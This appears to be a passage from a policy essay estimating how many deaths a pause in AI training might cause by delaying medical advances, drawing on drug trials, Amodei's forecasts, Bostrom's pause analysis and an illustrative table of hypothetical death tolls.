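One of the most advanced drugs designed with AI is rentosertib, a treatment for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, which scars the lungs and often kills within a few years. Its developer, Insilico Medicine, used AI to choose the target protein and design the molecule. In 2025 it published a trial of 71 patients in China. After 12 weeks, patients taking 60 milligrams once a day could breathe out about 98 millilitres more air than at the start, while patients taking a placebo could breathe out about 20 millilitres less. This is encouraging, but each group had fewer than 20 patients and the trial was too short to show whether the drug helps people live longer.

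The investment bank Goldman Sachs looked at about 100 drug candidates developed with AI and found an overall success rate of about 10%, compared with 6% historically, according to Faster, Please! The largest gains were in early trials. At a 10% success rate, a company has to test ten candidates on average for each approved drug, instead of about 17. The evidence is still weak. If 100 candidates had finished testing and their true success rate were 6%, ten or more would succeed by chance about 8% of the time.

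AI has also helped doctors find disease. Kristina Lång and colleagues randomly assigned about 106,000 Swedish women to ordinary breast screening or to screening in which AI helped read the scans. With AI, 1.55 women per 1,000 developed cancer between screenings, compared with 1.76 without it. That difference could be due to chance, but AI cut radiologists' reading work by 44%. A hospital short of radiologists could therefore screen more women with the same staff.

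These advances are useful but far too small to have noticeably changed the number of people who die each day. Isomorphic Labs, a drug company that grew out of Google, raised $5 billion in November 2026 but has not begun human trials, according to Newsroom America.

Amodei (2024), in *Machines of Loving Grace*, made a much larger prediction, that AI could compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10. He counted those 5 to 10 years from the arrival of "powerful AI", which he thought might come as early as 2026. This AI would be smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, work alone for days or weeks, and run as millions of copies. Two years later, Joel Thayer wrote in Townhall that Americans were entitled to ask which diseases had been cured. The question is reasonable, but the lack of cures doesn't refute the forecast, because powerful AI as Amodei defined it has arrived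 only recently, if at all.

Amodei (2026) has since made the prediction easier to check by writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI could cure most major diseases "in the next 5–10 years", which means between 2031 and 2036. MIT Technology Review called his timetable impossible because drugs spend seven years in human trials. That is slightly too strong, since seven years fit inside ten, and regulators moved much faster with the Covid vaccines. But seven-year trials would leave researchers about three years to discover treatments for nearly every major disease, and most of those treatments would have to succeed at the first attempt. Nine in ten AI-developed candidates still fail, so the forecast is very unlikely to come true by 2036 unless AI transforms testing as well as discovery.

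### Why slow trials don't make a delay harmless

Bostrom doubts that AI short of superintelligence would cut death rates quickly, which might seem to imply that a one-year pause would cause almost no extra deaths.

If a pause delays the discovery of a cure by a year, patients get it a year later, however long testing and manufacturing take. Suppose researchers would discover a cure in 2030 and patients would get it in 2040, after ten years of testing and manufacturing. If a pause moves the discovery to 2031, patients get the cure in 2041. If the cure would save a million people a year, a million more people die because of the pause.

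The length of testing does change who dies because of the pause. In this example, those who die are people who fall ill around 2040, many of whom are healthy now. The 85-year-old with five years left would probably die before the cure arrived, with or without the pause. Bostrom's models assume that death rates drop as soon as a superintelligence launches, which gives her a strong reason to want an early launch. If even a superintelligence had to wait years for trials, she would face the full risk of a launch and get very little of the medical benefit.

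Delaying discoveries would cause fewer deaths if something else, such as trial capacity, limits medical progress. If hospitals could run trials of only 100 new cancer drugs a year and 300 were already waiting, another 100 would join the back of the queue. Finding those 100 a year later would make little difference unless they were much better than the drugs ahead of them.

The loss is also smaller if scientists would have found the cure without more capable AI. Suppose AI would find it in 2030 and ordinary research would find it in 2033. A one-year pause delays the cure by a year, but a 20-year pause delays it by only three years.

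### The argument over cancer

Cancer kills about 600,000 Americans a year, according to Townhall, and roughly ten million people worldwide. People who say AI will cure it often mean quite different kinds of AI.

Slow Boring's *Can AI Cure Cancer?* describes a debate with the journalist Kelsey Piper in which several of them came up. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, puts his hopes in specialised tools such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins and helps scientists look for drugs. Greg Brockman, a co-founder of OpenAI, told a story about a man who sought a personalised treatment for his dog's cancer. ChatGPT helped the man find the right people and techniques, though it didn't make the drug. Amodei expects recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI until some later system can solve the problem.

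A pause on training more capable general models would block Amodei's route to a cure, but it need not affect AlphaFold or the chatbot the dog's owner used. Two people who agree that AI will cure cancer could therefore give very different estimates of how many cancer patients a pause would harm.

Piper expects progress against cancer to continue at roughly the pace of the past 40 years. She thinks language models do best when somebody can check their answers, and many answers in cancer biology are hard to check. A computer can test software in seconds, but a doctor may need years to find out whether a tumour has gone for good.

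Javorsky thinks Silicon Valley has repeatedly misunderstood what limits medical progress, and Marcus mostly agrees. He points out that researchers keep finding drugs that work in animals but prove unsafe in people. He also quotes David Ricks, the head of the drug company Eli Lilly, who said that chatbots are not particularly good at biology and chemistry because they learned from human language. But Marcus thinks Javorsky underrates better algorithms. He thinks beating cancer will take both reforms to drug development and deeper forms of AI that can reason about biology. If he is right, a ban on AI research could greatly harm cancer patients, while a limit on the size of language models might do them little harm.

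Faster, Please! makes a more modest case for optimism. The cost of developing a new drug has roughly doubled every nine years for decades, and AI could help reverse that trend by reducing failures. Patients would benefit even without a miracle cure. *Will AI cure cancer?* (Longworth, 2026) answers its own question with "probably not", but describes hopes for earlier detection and more personal treatment. Such benefits could save many thousands of lives a year, but not half of all the people who die.

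Thayer wants AI companies to use more of their computing power to fight disease. He cites an estimate that leading developers use less than 40% of it to run models for users, and proposes that they commit to raising that share to at least 75%. That would nearly double the computing power available for uses such as medical research. He also wants President Trump to direct the Genesis Mission, a federal programme that applies AI to science, to cure cancer before his term ends in January 2029.

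His deadline isn't credible, because a drug that entered human trials today would probably still be in them when the deadline arrived. He also suggests that a lack of computing power may now be the main obstacle to medical discovery, but the histories of tanespimycin and blood pressure pills give reasons to doubt that it is the main obstacle to saving lives. Still, his proposal shows that slowing AI doesn't have to slow medicine. If companies stopped trying to build more capable models and gave some of the spare computers to medical researchers, a pause could save lives in the short run.

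### Stopping training while people keep using AI

A pause on training would leave existing models in use. Rodriguez thinks these alone could transform medicine, because people have barely begun to use them. Pfizer's chief scientific officer, Chris Boshoff, told MIT Technology Review that his company already uses AI "for everything", including summarising thousands of safety reports, and these uses could continue during a pause.

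A pause on training therefore loses only the additional lives that the next models would have saved. Suppose, for illustration, that existing AI will eventually prevent 4% of deaths and that more capable AI would raise this to 10%. A one-year pause on training would then lead to extra deaths equal to 6% of a year's total, compared with 10% for a one-year ban on using any AI.

The pauses of 2026 were much closer to the first kind. OpenAI paused its biggest training run for a few weeks in the summer, after finding that its Astra model was extremely good at hacking. It used the time to tighten security and run more safety tests. According to Rodriguez, the testers said they couldn't tell whether Astra was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway.

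Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* reports that Anthropic postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage of building a model. The company said it would use the delay to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment. It also promised to wait 14 days before using each new leading model to make later ones more capable, and asked Congress to require every leading developer to wait 60 to 90 days. It continued to release products, including new models in September and November.

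Tech Trenches doubts that anyone outside Anthropic could confirm the delay, since only the company knew the original date. But the critic accepts that there was probably some delay, because Anthropic had also told investors about it and could have faced legal trouble for lying to them.

No published account appears to name a patient, drug or trial that any of these delays harmed. A delay of a few weeks is hard to detect in drug development, which takes more than ten years, and scientists could keep using the models they had. Anthropic's earlier decision to hold back its Mythos model from February to June is the most likely to have caused medical harm. Mythos already existed, so some researchers may have spent four months without a tool that would have helped them.

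The lack of documented harm doesn't prove that no harm occurred. If someone dies in 2038 because a cure arrived six weeks late, her family will have no way to connect her death to a delay in AI training in 2026.

### How Amodei counts the cost

Amodei has personal reasons to take the harm of delay seriously. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and that he himself survived an early cancer that doctors could not have treated 50 years ago. He still wants to slow AI development, because he thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger now that researchers can learn a lot from existing systems. He argues that a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, since studying the models of that time to understand dangerous AI would have been like experimenting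 on bacteria to understand human psychology.

He says that a coordinated slowdown need not sacrifice the companies' commercial advantage or America's lead. He doesn't estimate how many deaths the extra year or two would cause. But he says that pacing the frontier means giving companies time to make models safe without halting training or technical progress, and such a slowdown would cause fewer deaths than a full stop.

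But the better the medicine Amodei expects from AI, the more people would die waiting for it under his own proposal. He told investors that AI will soon cure most major diseases, so he can't also treat a delay as nearly harmless. He could reply that the reduction in danger is worth those deaths, and by the earlier break-even calculation he might well be right, but he would need to estimate both the reduction and the deaths. Zvi makes a similar complaint about the risk in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, where he says Amodei asserts, rather than argues, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

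### A range of possible deaths

The figures below illustrate how much the answer depends on the assumptions, and are not forecasts. They are based on 63 million deaths a year and a one-week delay in life-saving treatments for each week of pause. The percentage is the share of a year's deaths that those treatments would prevent.

| Share of deaths AI would have prevented | Six-week delay | One-year delay | Ten-year delay |
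|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 72,500 | 630,000 | 6.3 million |
| 10% | 725,000 | 6.3 million | 63 million |
| 50% | 3.6 million | 31.5 million | 315 million |

Even the 1% row assumes a remarkable achievement, roughly equivalent to ending all cancer deaths in the United States. To reach 10%, AI would have to prevent nearly two-thirds of cancer deaths worldwide, or an equal number from other causes. To reach 50%, it would have to prevent roughly 70% of deaths from age-related disease, including in countries where patients can't get existing drugs.

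No evidence so far suggests that present AI, or a slightly better version, would soon get beyond the first row. The 50% row depends on a working superintelligence and on governments delivering its treatments to almost everyone. Someone who believes both are likely should expect a year's pause to result in a very large number of deaths.

The table probably overstates the effect of a short pause on training. If chips improved during a one-year pause and developers then made up half the lost time, treatments would be delayed by only six months, and each figure would fall by half. Like the earlier break-even calculations, the table counts every prevented death equally.

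### When a short pause becomes a long one

The length of a pause matters more than almost anything else about it. Each extra year adds roughly the same number of deaths, until other research finds the cures that AI would have found. Safety research, however, may bring smaller gains as the pause goes on, as it does in Bostrom's models.

A small chance of a very long pause can account for most of the expected loss of life. Suppose governments agree to stop for one year, but there is a one in ten chance that the pause will last 50. The expected length is then 5.9 years, five of which come from the 50-year case. If AI would have prevented 10% of deaths, the expected loss is about 37 million lives, compared with 6.3 million for a pause that lasts only one year. However, scientists would probably find many of the cures by other means during those 50 years.

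In 2023 Matthew Barnett argued that moratoriums on technology tend either to end quickly or to become permanent bans. Biologists stopped some experiments on recombining DNA in 1974 and resumed them under safety rules within about two years. Many countries banned human cloning around 2000 and show no sign of lifting the bans. Barnett thought a campaign for an unspecified pause could help produce a permanent one.

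Bostrom suggests that governments that had agreed to launch a superintelligence on a certain date could put it off each time the date arrived. He compares them to a man who decides to go for a swim but balks at the cold water. The man still wants to swim, just not yet, and he may feel the same a minute later. Bostrom thinks competition would probably prevent such delays if several companies or countries were involved, but he worries about a single dominant developer or an international body that could choose the date.

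For this reason, he finds it relatively attractive for a leading company to pause and use its lead for extra safety work. That pause ends automatically when a rival catches up, though he estimates current leads at only a few months. A government moratorium can last much longer, especially if it comes from a popular movement against AI rather than from officials with a narrow technical aim. A strict global ban is the most likely to become permanent, because nobody could continue the work.

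Governments that refuse to pause AI could still end up banning it permanently. Germany closed its nuclear reactors for good after an accident in Japan, and an AI disaster that killed a million people could turn the public against the technology far more than a one-year moratorium would. A short pause that prevented such a disaster might bring medicine developed with AI sooner.

Bostrom lists many other ways a pause, or a campaign for one, could backfire. If a pause comes too early, people may decide it was pointless and refuse to pause later, when it would do more good. Badly written rules could slow useful applications, possibly including medical ones, without making anyone safer. Developers might move to less scrupulous countries or carry on in secret. The economy might fall into recession, and governments might build a surveillance system to enforce the pause and keep using it after the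 pause ends.

He also warns that chips and algorithms could keep improving while developers are forbidden to train new models. When the ban ended, developers could make a sudden leap, and society would have had no practice with intermediate systems. Fewer people would die from delayed medicine because AI would catch up quickly, but the technology could be more dangerous when it arrived.

Bostrom also mentions some benefits, such as more money for safety research from people who want to avoid a ban. He doesn't estimate how likely any of these effects are, so they can't be added to the table, but they give more reason to worry about some pauses than others. He suggests that the United States and China might limit several of the risks by suspending large training runs for a fixed period, with inspectors checking that their biggest AI centres are idle.

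Keeping data centres "idle", as this plan proposes, would also stop their medical research. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* points out that a data centre training a new model looks, from outside, exactly like one answering questions about recipes. Inspectors could easily confirm that a centre had shut down, but they would need much closer access to check that one still working on cancer wasn't also training a more powerful AI.
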